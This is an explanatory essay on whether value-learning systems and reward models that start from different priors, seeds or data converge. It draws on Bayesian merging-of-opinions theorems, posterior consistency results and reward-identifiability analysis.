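# Do value learning processes that start from different data converge or stay path dependent?

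## What would it mean for two value learners to converge?

Value learning means building machines that infer what people want or approve of from data such as choices, comparisons, ratings or text. Engineers use it because writing human values down by hand has proved very hard. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) study a version in which a program watches people act and infers the values behind their actions. They credit Soares with naming the wider challenge "the value learning problem". Every such program starts with some initial assumptions and a particular batch of data. Two programs converge if they start with different assumptions and data but end up with the same values.

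In a simple case, two systems, A and B, both learn from people who read a question and two answers and pick the better one. From many such picks, each system has to learn which answers are better in general, including answers nobody has rated.

Most systems of this kind store what they learn as a reward function, which gives each answer a score for how good it is. The Bradley-Terry model uses these scores to predict which answer people will prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 as 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If answer 1 scores 2 and answer 2 scores 1, the model predicts that people will prefer answer 1 about 73% of the time. A system that scores the same answers 7 and 6 makes the same prediction, because only the difference between the scores matters.

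A textbook learner starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the possible reward functions before seeing any data. It updates these on the data to get its posterior. Suppose people favour either short answers or long ones, and the kind they favour wins 70% of comparisons. System A starts out 90% sure that they favour short answers, and system B only 10% sure. If short answers win seven of the first ten comparisons, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, moves A to 99.6% and B to 77%. After twenty comparisons, with fourteen wins for short answers, both are at 99% or above. The gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 23 and then to 1 as the data outweighs their priors.

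Language models have no explicit prior, but their starting weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, play a similar role. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then learns to imitate example answers. To get a reward model, developers usually take a model fine-tuned this way, add a small layer that outputs a single score, and train it on human comparisons until the preferred answers tend to score higher. Preference optimisation further trains a language model to raise the probability of answers that people prefer, or that a reward model used in their place scores highly. The random seed, a number that sets things like the initial values of new weights and the order of the data, introduces chance at each stage. Lambert advises developers to train with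 several seeds at their best settings, because the seed can have a real effect on the final model.

### How two learners can start differently

The most obvious difference is in the prior or the starting weights. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom".

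Two learners may also see different samples from the same people. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate parts of one preference dataset, then used one to train a language model. The language model's scores from both reward models rose, but a gap between the scores grew as the language model moved away from its starting point.

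Two learners may also receive the same data in a different order. Order makes no difference for systems A and B above, since the posterior depends only on how many comparisons went each way. It may matter for a neural network that learns in small steps. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports on ten reward models trained on the same comparisons in randomised order. Their scores were similar on most comparisons but varied widely on a long tail of others. Some of the labels were probably wrong, so it is hard to say how much of this variation came from order alone.

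Two learners may also start with data from different people. *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) fine-tuned one small base model on several preference datasets and got differently distributed scores on the same test data. The datasets differ in task and subject as well as in who did the rating, so the experiment does not isolate human disagreement. When the data come from different people, divergence need not be a fault, because two accurate learners should learn different values if the two populations want different things.

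Finally, a learner's own actions can determine what data it learns from. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates offline training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online training, where developers keep collecting new comparisons as the model changes. In online training, people rate the model's current outputs, so a model that has drifted towards long answers will mostly get comparisons between long answers and may never get the evidence about short ones that would have corrected it.

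### What might converge

Two learners can agree in one respect and disagree in another, so a test of convergence should compare at least their predictions of what people will say, their reward functions, and their behaviour in both familiar and new cases.

Suppose that in every training pair for systems A and B, one answer is a hundred words longer than the other and also contains one more correct fact. People pick the longer answer 73% of the time. System A's learned reward function gives one point per hundred words, while system B's gives one point per correct fact. Both correctly predict the 73%. Any weighted average of the two rules would fit just as well, and a million more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish between them. The two systems also behave alike in familiar cases, since both choose the longer, more factual answer.

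Systems A and B agree perfectly about the people in the data, but that doesn't show whether they agree about a padded answer that is two hundred words longer than its rival and has two fewer correct facts. System A puts the chance that people will prefer the padded answer at 88%, and System B puts it at 12%.

The reward functions differed all along, but some differences are harmless. A function that scores a pair of answers 7 and 6 ranks them the same way as one that scores them 2 and 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a test: the leftover ambiguity does not matter for a given use if all the reward functions that would produce the same data give the same result in that use. The length rule and the fact rule pass this test when the use is choosing between answers like the training pairs,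 but fail when it is choosing between any two answers.

For tasks that involve a sequence of actions, *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) lists changes to the rewards that never alter the best course of action. One can multiply every reward by a positive number, add a constant to every reward, or apply potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step's reward. Here Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. Over a whole sequence, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state. It therefore makes sense to count two reward functions as the same if they differ only by changes like these.

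Two models trained on the same reward function can still behave differently. Lambert shows that when preference optimisation penalises a model for moving away from its starting point, the ideal result gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the difference in reward doubles the odds of answer 1 over answer 2. A model that starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of answer 1 ends at 8 to 1, while a model that starts at 1 to 4 ends at 1 to 2 and still usually gives answer 2.

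Eisenstein and colleagues found something close to the padded-answer problem in real systems. They pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size. On a Reddit summarisation task, the 25 largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy on unseen comparisons similar to their training data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when picking the best of 16 newly generated summaries, two models with different pretraining seeds chose differently more than half the time.

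Two models can each be right 71% of the time and err on different items, so equal accuracy does not show that they make the same predictions. Choosing different favourites from sixteen summaries also does not prove that two models have different values, since the sixteen may well include near-ties. But near-ties alone would not explain why the reward models with another pretraining seed scored the chosen summaries significantly lower than the model that chose them did.

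### How to measure the distance between learners

Raw scores are a poor measure of convergence. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared one frozen base and one dataset, with only the scoring layer trained separately. The variance of their scores for the same answer averaged above 4 on each of four test sets. A further check showed that constant offsets don't fully explain this variance, but it would not rule out differences in scale, which don't change which answer scores highest.

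For predictions, the standard measure in the theory is total variation distance. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines it as the largest gap between the probabilities that two learners give to any event. On the single question of the padded answer, systems A and B are 0.76 apart. The measure becomes much stricter when the events can be about the whole future. If one learner gives the first answer a 50% chance in every comparison and the other gives it 51%, they are only 0.01 apart on any one comparison. But their total variation distance over the next million comparisons is close to 1, because the 51% learner is almost certain that the first answer will win more than 50.5% of them and the 50% learner is almost certain that it won't.

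Experiments with language models often use a measure that is easier to compute. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This is the average difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that two models give to the next piece of text, weighted by the first model's probabilities. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions.

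The simplest measure of convergence in behaviour is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two learners choose the same option. It doesn't account for confidence, so a disagreement in which each learner favours its choice by 51% to 49% counts as much as one in which the split is 99% to 1%.

Rank correlation measures how closely two learners agree on the order of the options. In Spearman's version, 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. It suits reward models because their scores don't need to share a scale. Eisenstein and colleagues had pairs of reward models rank five answers to each prompt while training a language model against one reward model. The average correlation fell as training went on, and it was lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds.

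Rank correlation can also hide disagreement about the top answer, which matters most. If two learners rank 16 answers the same way except for swapping first and second place, the correlation is 0.997, yet they will choose different answers every time. None of these measures means much unless we know which cases it covers, since systems A and B score perfectly on familiar pairs.

### When a gap counts as path dependence

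A learner is path dependent if its end result depends on where it started or on the order of events, and not only on the total evidence. In *Path Dependence*, the political scientist Scott Page (2006) uses the term more strictly, for processes in which the order of events matters. He coins "phat dependence" for processes in which the events matter but their order does not. Sensitivity to initial conditions is a third concept. Discussions of machine learning tend not to distinguish the three, which does little harm as long as the writer says what varied between the runs.

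Page also distinguishes between history affecting what happens next and history affecting where a process settles, and this distinction matters more for value learners. In early Stuart England, for example, men took turns in elected office. The next holder of a seat depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each eligible man held it about equally often. A value learner may likewise show traces of its starting point for a long time but eventually lose them.

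That makes path dependence easy to confuse with a lack of data. After ten comparisons, systems A and B were 23 points apart on whether people favour short answers, but this was because they had too little data, not because their starting points had a lasting effect. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the predictions of two such learners must merge as shared evidence grows, given a condition on their priors. In practice, one can add data and see whether the gap keeps shrinking. A gap that levels off is a better sign of path dependence, though no finite experiment can rule out very slow convergence. The kind of data also matters. More pairs in which length and facts go together would not separate the length rule from the fact rule, but a modest number of padded answers would.

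Convergence doesn't guarantee that the learners are right, either. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives the extreme case of a learner whose prior puts all its weight on one value, so no evidence can change its belief. If two learners both start out certain that people care only about length, they will always agree, but both will be wrong if people care about facts. Eisenstein and colleagues found a milder form of this problem when they combined the scores of several reward models, hoping that individual errors would cancel. Many did, but summarisers trained for quality were still too wordy because every reward model in the group made the same mistake.

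## When do learners with different priors come to predict the same things?

Suppose two learners predict how often people will approve of a certain kind of answer. Each starts with a Beta distribution, the usual prior for an unknown rate between 0 and 1. Its two parameters act like counts of approvals and disapprovals seen before the data begin. The pessimistic learner starts with Beta(1, 9), as if one person in ten had approved, and the optimistic learner starts with Beta(9, 1), as if nine in ten had.

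Both then see the same n verdicts, of which k are approvals. Bayes' rule adds the new counts to the old ones. The pessimist's posterior mean, which is also its probability that the next person will approve, becomes (1 + k)/(n + 10), and the optimist's becomes (9 + k)/(n + 10). The k cancels when we subtract, so the two means differ by 8/(n + 10) however people vote. The gap is 0.8 at the start, 0.073 after 100 verdicts and 0.008 after 1,000. If 700 of the 1,000 people approve, the pessimist predicts 69.4% approval and the optimist 70.2%.

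If each learner instead has its own sample of n people from the same population, the gap becomes 8 plus the difference between the two approval counts, all divided by n + 10. If the true approval rate is 70%, that difference has a standard deviation of about 6 after 100 verdicts each and 20 after 1,000. Beyond about 150 verdicts each, chance differences between the samples typically affect the gap more than the priors do. After 1,000, the priors contribute 0.008 to the gap, while a typical chance difference contributes 0.020. With a hundred times more data, the priors' contribution would shrink about a hundredfold, but the typical chance difference would shrink only tenfold.

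The predictions converge in both cases, but for different reasons, and the general theorems behind the two cases have different conditions.

### The Blackwell-Dubins theorem

Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem covers learners who see the same data. It applies to far more than Beta priors, including priors under which each verdict may depend on all earlier ones. Nielsen and Stewart's *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* states the theorem's conditions for two learners, P and Q, whose probabilities are also written P and Q.

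- The evidence is shared. Both learners see the same data, and Q does not rule out any finite stretch of data that P considers possible.
- The evidence is increasing, so each stage adds to what the learners already know.
- The evidence is complete, so the data eventually settle every question on which the learners have probabilities.
- P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q: whatever Q gives probability zero, P does too.

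Under these conditions, P gives probability 1 to merging with Q, meaning that the total variation distance between their forecasts of the entire remaining future goes to zero. If Q is also absolutely continuous with respect to P, then Q also gives merging probability 1.

Completeness is easy to overlook in value learning. If the verdicts can never distinguish the length rule from the fact rule, the theorem covers only the learners' predictions about verdicts. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed that learners can also disagree forever if they are unsure how their evidence relates to the truth.

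The pessimist and the optimist meet all the conditions if the only open question is the approval rate, because both priors give some weight to every interval of rates between 0 and 1. But merging in this sense can be slow. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, uses a very similar pair of priors, Beta(1, 8) and Beta(8, 1), for the bias of a coin. An endless run of flips would reveal the bias exactly, so the distance between the learners' forecasts of the whole future equals the distance between their posteriors for the bias. After n flips, the width of each posterior shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the gap between their centres in proportion to 1/n, so the posteriors gradually overlap more. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, the distance fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 flips. By then, the learners' probabilities of heads on the next flip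 differed by only about 0.011.

In the approval example, the same approximation implies that if 70% of people approve, the pessimist's and the optimist's predictions for the next verdict will be within 0.01 of each other after 790 verdicts. Their forecasts of the whole future would take nearly half a million verdicts to get that close.

How fast the learners converge also depends on how much weight their priors gave to the true rate. QuantEcon ran 80 simulations in which the coin's bias was drawn from the pessimistic prior. After 2,000 flips, the distance still averaged 0.30. The slowest runs had coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, a range the optimist had given almost no weight.

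### Why lasting disagreement needs different views of what is possible

The usual proof tracks the likelihood ratio Zₙ, which is the probability that P gave to the first n observations divided by the probability that Q gave to them. Under Q, Zₙ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Because Zₙ is also never negative, it must converge to some limit Z. Absolute continuity ensures that, under P, Z is certain to be finite and above zero.

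Once the ratio has almost stopped moving, new data no longer favour one learner's forecasts over the other's, so the forecasts must nearly coincide. According to QuantEcon, the distance between the forecasts after n observations equals the expected value of |Z − Zₙ|, by Q's probabilities given the data so far, divided by 2Zₙ. This distance goes to zero because the numerator does and the denominator does not.

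In the approval example, with a true rate of 70%, the ratio of the pessimist's probability for the whole sequence of verdicts to the optimist's settles near (0.3/0.7)⁸, or about 1 to 879. The optimist gained a large lead by predicting the early verdicts much better, but the lead then stopped growing. By contrast, two learners who are certain from the start that the approval rate is 50% and 60% respectively will never change their estimates. If the true rate is 60%, the 60% learner will continue to predict better on average, and the ratio of the 50% learner's probability to the 60% learner's will fall towards zero.

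Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, found this proof elegant but unintuitive and replaced it with one about bets. Suppose the two stubborn learners agree before each verdict that the 50% learner will pay the 60% learner $9 if the next person approves and receive $11 if not. The 50% learner expects to gain 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 9 = $1, and the 60% learner expects to gain 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 11 = $1. Over an endless series of such bets, the law of large numbers makes each learner certain that it will average a profit of $1 per bet. One learner's profit is the other's loss, so each is certain of an outcome that the other considers impossible, which absolute continuity forbids.

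Miller and Sanchirico show that if two learners keep disagreeing by more than some amount ε about events that resolve in finite time, one can build a sequence of non-overlapping bets that both learners expect to win, with no payment larger than 2/ε. Even a small disagreement that never fades therefore implies total disagreement about what can happen in the long run.

### A guarantee by the learner's own lights

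The theorem gives merging probability 1 as calculated under P itself. An exercise in the QuantEcon lecture shows how much this can matter. A narrow learner spreads its prior evenly over rates between 0 and ½, and a broad learner over rates between 0 and 1. The narrow learner is absolutely continuous with respect to the broad one, because it gives probability 0 to every event that the broad one does. The narrow learner therefore assigns probability 1 to their merging.

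Suppose 70% of people approve. The broad learner's prediction converges to 70%, while the narrow learner's posterior concentrates just below 50%, as close to 70% as its prior allows. Both learners followed Bayes' rule, but the narrow learner was wrong to be certain that they would come to agree. At each stage, the distance between their forecasts of the whole future equals the broad learner's probability that the rate is above ½. QuantEcon simulated 40 runs of 3,000 flips with rates drawn from the broad prior, and every run ended with this distance within 0.004 of either 0 or 1.

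Nielsen and Stewart prove that this all-or-nothing pattern is general, in a result they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law. It rests on a standard theorem by which any P splits into two parts relative to Q:

P = δA + (1 − δ)S

Here A is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, while S and Q are mutually singular, meaning that S gives probability 1 to some event that Q gives probability 0. The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. If the evidence is shared, increasing and complete, P gives probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to the distance between them going to 1, its maximum. If P is the broad learner's prior and Q is the narrow learner's, δ is ½.

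The reason is that P is equivalent to a lottery that picks A with probability δ and S otherwise. If it picks A, the Blackwell-Dubins theorem applies and the learners merge. If it picks S, some event has probability 1 under S and probability 0 under Q, and updating cannot change a probability of 0 or 1. P therefore cannot coherently give positive probability to anything in between, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or one that swings back and forth forever.

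Therefore, if P assigns probability 1 to merging with Q under shared, increasing and complete evidence, δ must be 1. So absolute continuity is necessary as well as sufficient. Nielsen and Stewart credit this converse to Kalai and Lehrer (1992), economists studying when players in a repeated game learn to predict one another.

Learners can polarize and still make the same predictions. Suppose P gives a 20% chance to a rate of exactly ½ and spreads the other 80% evenly between 0 and 1, while Q spreads everything evenly. Then δ is 0.8. If people are split exactly in half, P's probability for a rate of exactly ½ goes to 1, Q's stays at zero, and the distance between them goes to 1. Yet both predict that the next person has a 50% chance of approving. The narrow and broad learners above also polarize by Nielsen and Stewart's definition, but they end up 20 points apart on every new person, so they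 could act differently as a result.

A weaker kind of merging is enough for most practical purposes. Under what Kalai and Lehrer call weak merging, forecasts converge for any fixed number of coming observations, even if they don't converge for the whole future. Suppose one learner thinks each person has a 50% chance of approving, and another thinks the mth person's chance is ½ + 0.2/√m. By the 10,000th person, their forecasts differ by only 0.002. But the squares of these gaps add up to infinity, so by Kakutani's theorem the learners' probability distributions are mutually singular and never merge in the strong sense. If the gap were 0.2/m, the squares would have a finite sum and the learners would merge fully.

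Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, relax the requirement further by asking only that predictions about the near future become close at almost all times. They find many cases where this happens without absolute continuity, such as when a learner's prior is suitably spread out around the true process. This weaker requirement is enough for a value learner that only has to predict the next few ratings.

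The Blackwell-Dubins theorem guarantees merging only "with probability 1", which leaves another gap. The pessimist and the optimist both give probability zero to a rate of exactly 0.7, as they do to every other exact value, so the theorem doesn't apply if the true rate is 0.7. They still merge, but the proof relies on the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, by which both posteriors approach the same normal curve around the observed rate. The philosopher of science John Earman complained that the equivalent phrase "almost surely" can be used to hide unpleasant facts. Clark Glymour, another philosopher of science, made a related objection that theorems about convergence to the truth show that Bayesians are certain they will reach it, but don't show that they will.

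### Can anyone demand absolute continuity?

Merging matters to Bayesians because it answers the old complaint that science looks subjective if everyone may choose their own prior. Edwards, Lindman and Savage replied in 1963 that initially divergent opinions merge, and that this is one reason people call empirical research objective. Their reply is convincing only to the extent that absolute continuity is justified.

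Miller and Sanchirico think the condition gets its appeal from small examples. When the list of possibilities is finite, requiring every learner to give each one some probability excludes only dogmatic learners. With endless sequences of data, there are uncountably many possibilities, so every prior must give some events probability zero. For example, a learner that treats all sequences of approvals and disapprovals of the same length as equally likely is certain that the long-run approval rate is 50%, even though it seems open-minded. After a thousand approvals in a row, it will still predict a 50% chance that the next person approves.

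They also suggest picturing a prior as a tree in which each node is a possible history, with the learner's probabilities for what comes next. Bayes' rule only translates between this picture and the usual one, so it gives no reason why two learners' probabilities should start to match far out in the tree. Miller and Sanchirico (1997) proved a theorem to this effect in *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*. If two priors are drawn independently from a population that meets fairly loose conditions on variety, then with probability 1 the two learners have no chance of merging even weakly, and the priors are mutually singular.

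This result is less damaging than the paper's title suggests, because many of the priors it covers are ones nobody would build into a learner. In one of Miller and Sanchirico's examples, a separate coin toss at every node sets the chance of the next outcome to either 1/3 or 2/3, so past data don't help predict the future. The theorem does establish that Bayes' rule alone doesn't produce agreement, and that any agreement comes from structure the priors share. Miller and Sanchirico draw a similar conclusion and call for explicit restrictions on beliefs, based on evidence about how people learn.

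Nielsen and Stewart think absolute continuity could not be a requirement of rationality. Such a requirement would have to specify which probabilities everyone's prior should be absolutely continuous with respect to, and in large spaces no single choice covers all priors. They also point out that absolute continuity is a poor measure of how close two learners' opinions are. Two learners who give an event probabilities of 99% and 1% can satisfy the condition, while two who give it one in a million and zero cannot.

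Their law makes that last example somewhat less worrying. If the one-in-a-million event is the whole of the breach, then δ is 0.999999, and the learner that considers the event possible gives polarisation a chance of one in a million. A small breach is therefore a small worry in advance, and becomes a serious one only if the excluded possibility turns out to be true, because the learner that excluded it can never recover.

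Earman is sceptical of merging theorems in general, but he suggests in their defence that decisions about what gets probability zero may help to define a scientific community. Members of one community would then assign probability zero to the same things by definition. Nielsen and Stewart answer that this comes close to begging the question, because the definition doesn't show whether any actual group of researchers agrees in this way.

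They are right about the descriptive claim, but the defence works better as advice. People who want data to be able to settle their disagreements have a good reason to agree on a list of possibilities first, even if rationality doesn't require it. Designers of learning systems can build in a shared list. For example, any two learners given Beta priors over the same approval rate satisfy the condition in both directions. But the shared list may leave out the truth. Miller and Sanchirico also note that when learners restrict themselves to an agreed countable list, most of the learning happens in choosing the list.

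A more recent defence keeps the restriction but makes it less arbitrary. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) considers only priors that a computer could calculate. It proves that a given prior weakly merges with all sufficiently close computable priors along a data sequence exactly when the sequence obeys a certain family of computable statistical laws. This replaces the phrase "with probability 1" by a description of the sequences on which merging happens. The result still requires the priors to be close enough at the start.

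### Countable additivity and doubtful evidence

Blackwell and Dubins also assume that probabilities are countably additive, which means that the probability that one of infinitely many exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice require this only for finitely many events. *Merging and Testing Opinions* (Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni, 2014) shows that two learners can satisfy Savage's axioms, have compatible opinions and still disagree for ever.

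Without countable additivity, a learner can be compatible with an opinion Q and still never move closer to it. This can happen when the learner's opinion is an even mixture of Q and another opinion, R, that gives the same probability as Q to every finite stretch of data but differs from Q about infinite ones, so no data will ever favour Q over R. Countable additivity rules out such pairs, because the probabilities of finite stretches then determine all the others. Pomatto and colleagues prove that an opinion keeps the Blackwell-Dubins property exactly when it is not a mixture of this kind.

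The theorem also assumes that learners become certain of each piece of evidence. But a rater may click the wrong button or leave an ambiguous comment. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating on uncertain evidence. If a comment makes a learner 90% confident that the person approved, the learner's new probability for any claim is 0.9 times its earlier probability given approval plus 0.1 times its earlier probability given disapproval.

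*Merging of Opinions and Probability Kinematics* (Huttegger, 2015) extends merging to some learners that use Jeffrey's rule. Their opinions merge under what Huttegger calls hard shifts, where the evidence fixes the same new probabilities for both learners (90% approval, say) whatever they thought before. Merging generally fails under soft shifts, where the new probabilities also depend on the learners' earlier opinions. A system that interprets an ambiguous comment using its existing beliefs about people undergoes soft shifts.

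Even for hard shifts, Huttegger needs extra conditions, which Stewart and Nielsen spell out in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*. One is that learners expect their future probabilities for the evidence to equal their present ones on average. Stewart and Nielsen then extend the result from pairs to groups. If every prior in the group is a mixture of the same finite set of priors, and all of them agree on what has probability zero, the group merges together, meaning that for any chosen distance, there is a single time after which every pair is within that distance.

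### Separate samples from one source

None of this covers learners that see different data. They usually never merge in the strong sense of the Blackwell-Dubins theorem. If the pessimist and the optimist each see a separate sample of n people, their posteriors still narrow in proportion to 1/√n, but the gap between the centres now shrinks at the same rate, so the curves never overlap fully. The average distance between their forecasts of the whole future approaches about 0.39 as n grows.

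The learners' predictions for the next person still converge, because each learner's estimate separately approaches the true rate. Statisticians call this posterior consistency, meaning that the posterior concentrates in smaller and smaller regions around the truth as data accumulate. If both samples come from the same source, two consistent learners must end up close to each other, even if they never see each other's data.

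*On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) reviews when Bayesian learners are consistent. Joseph Doob proved in the late 1940s that a Bayesian learner is consistent for all true values except a set to which its own prior gives probability zero. This guarantee, too, is relative to the learner's own prior, and it doesn't identify the exceptions. Work in the 1960s by Freedman and by Lorraine Schwartz gave a more useful result, which is that in smooth models with finitely many parameters, the learner is consistent exactly when every neighbourhood of the true value has positive prior probability. The pessimist and the optimist both meet this condition for every possible approval rate.

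The test fails with infinitely many parameters. Freedman imagined a learner estimating the probabilities of a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The true probabilities follow a geometric distribution with parameter ¼. He built a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this truth, yet as data accumulate, the posterior converges to a geometric distribution with parameter ¾. Freedman later proved that such failures are typical in a topological sense, because the pairs of prior and truth for which the posterior converges to the truth form a negligible set.

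Bayesians replied that nobody would use a prior like that, so Diaconis and Freedman examined one that a practising statistician had recommended. The task is to estimate a quantity from repeated measurements whose errors have a symmetric but otherwise unknown distribution. The learner has a normal prior for the quantity and a Dirichlet prior for the error distribution, which is a standard choice when a distribution is unknown. The Dirichlet prior is centred on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails.

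Suppose the true value is 0 and the errors have three peaks, a narrow one at 0 and two others, near +3 and −3, that hold most of the probability. The average of the measurements would converge to 0. The Bayesian estimate instead is near +2.8 about half the time and near −2.8 the other half, because a Cauchy curve fits two distant clusters best when centred at one of those values. The estimate keeps jumping between the two as more data arrive. So two learners with the same prior and separate large samples from the same source will have estimates on opposite sides of the true value about half the time.

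Diaconis and Freedman concluded that in high-dimensional problems "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". Their proofs concern infinite data. They expected the same trouble in large finite samples but had not yet measured it. The failure also depends on the error distribution and the choice of prior. The same prior is consistent if the errors have a single peak. For the infinite die, certain families of priors, including Dirichlet priors, are consistent for every truth, and any prior has a consistent one arbitrarily close to it. A designer can therefore often avoid the problem, but may not notice it just by looking at the prior.

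This matters for value learning because the learner usually has to estimate more than a single approval rate. A reward function that covers every possible answer to every possible question has no natural limit on its number of parameters, so a learner whose prior gives some weight to every possible reward function may still not find the right one.

Diaconis and Freedman also show that, under mild conditions, a learner's prior is consistent exactly when every other learner, whatever its prior, assigns probability 1 to the two merging in a weak sense on shared data. They recommend checking a prior before using it by what they call the "what if" method, which means generating imaginary data from a known truth, computing the posterior and seeing whether it is acceptable. For a value learner, that would mean simulating raters whose preferences the designer has chosen, giving separate samples of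 their ratings to several copies of the learner, and checking whether the copies recover those preferences.

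## Does agreeing on what people will say mean agreeing on what they value?

The Blackwell-Dubins theorem guarantees agreement only on questions that the data eventually settle. The data may never settle what people value, because raters report their choices and not the scores those choices are based on. Two learners can therefore make the same predictions about every future choice and still disagree about what people want.

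Suppose every training comparison is between a true answer that flatters the reader and a false one that doesn't. One learner assigns a probability of 0.75 to the hypothesis that people want truth and 0.25 to the hypothesis that they want flattery. A second learner reverses these probabilities. Under both hypotheses, the true answer scores one point higher, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred.

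Bayes' rule multiplies a learner's odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to the observed choice. Here that ratio is always 1, so after a million comparisons the first learner's odds on truth are still 3 to 1 and the second learner's are still 1 to 3. The learners predict the next choice identically from the start but will never agree on the reason for it. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. In this case the choice probabilities are identified, but the reward function is not.

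Both learners now also see comparisons between a true, unflattering answer and a false, flattering one. People choose the true answer 73% of the time if they want truth and 27% if they want flattery. Each judgement for the true answer multiplies the odds that people want truth by 0.731/0.269, which is e, or about 2.72, and each judgement against it divides them by the same number. A lead of ten judgements for the true answer therefore multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The first learner's odds rise to about 66,000 to 1 and the second learner's to about 7,300 to 1, so both are more than 99.98% sure that people want truth. If people do want truth, reaching that lead takes about 22 comparisons on average.

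This only works if the raters can tell which answer is true. If they can't, they will choose the more flattering answer even if they want the true one, and both learners will become confident in the wrong hypothesis.

### Sorting reward functions by the data they produce

Skalse and colleagues generalize this problem. They treat a data source as a function f that takes the true reward function R and returns the unlimited data R would produce. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂), and these groups form the invariance partition of f. Even unlimited data reveal only which group contains the true reward function. Where a learner ends up within that group depends on its prior, its starting weights or the details of its algorithm, so differences between learners there can remain however much data they receive.

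Let g be a use of the learned reward function, such as picking the best answer to a question. The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter for g when f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Further processing can't remove the ambiguity, because anything computed from the data inherits it. If the comparisons don't separate truth from flattery, neither a reward model trained on them nor a language model trained on that reward model can do so without outside information.

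### What different kinds of data leave open

Many value learners use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's actions. If the person always acts optimally, the data show which actions are best in each situation but little about how much better they are. Someone who always takes the train instead of the bus may like the train slightly more or a hundred times more. Skalse and colleagues prove that optimal behaviour cannot rule out any change to the reward function that keeps the same actions optimal in every situation.

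A noisily rational person takes better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes, so how often they act on a preference reflects its size. Two kinds of change to the rewards still don't affect behaviour, one of which is potential shaping. It adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step.

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated to avoid the flu. A program watching her might instead infer that she likes being vaccinated. Suppose the trip to the clinic is worth −4 points to her, a healthy winter is worth 10, and staying at home leads to flu, which is worth 0. She counts later rewards at 0.9 of their value, so going is worth −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5 and staying is worth 0.

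Now let Φ be 10 for being vaccinated and 0 for every other state. The reward for the trip rises by 0.9 × 10 = 9, from −4 to 5, while the reward for the healthy winter falls by 10, from 10 to 0. Going is still worth 5. Under the new reward function, Miriam enjoys being vaccinated and doesn't care about her health in winter. Both reward functions predict the same behaviour, including how often she makes a mistake, so watching her make this choice will never show which is right.

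The other hidden change moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action. Suppose Miriam often orders a surprise dinner that is fish half the time and meat half the time. Scores of 10 for fish and 0 for meat average 5, and so do scores of 0 and 10, so her orders would be the same either way. But if the restaurant stopped serving fish, the dinner would be worth 0 under the first set of scores and 10 under the second, which could change whether she still orders it.

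Comparisons can reveal more. Skalse and colleagues consider raters who compare stretches of behaviour and whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known level of noise. If the raters can compare any two stretches, including single steps, then unlimited data determine the reward for every possible step. Comparing Miriam's trip alone with her healthy winter alone would show which one she values. If the raters compare only complete sequences from a starting state, their comparisons can't reveal potential shaping as long as Φ is the same for every starting state.

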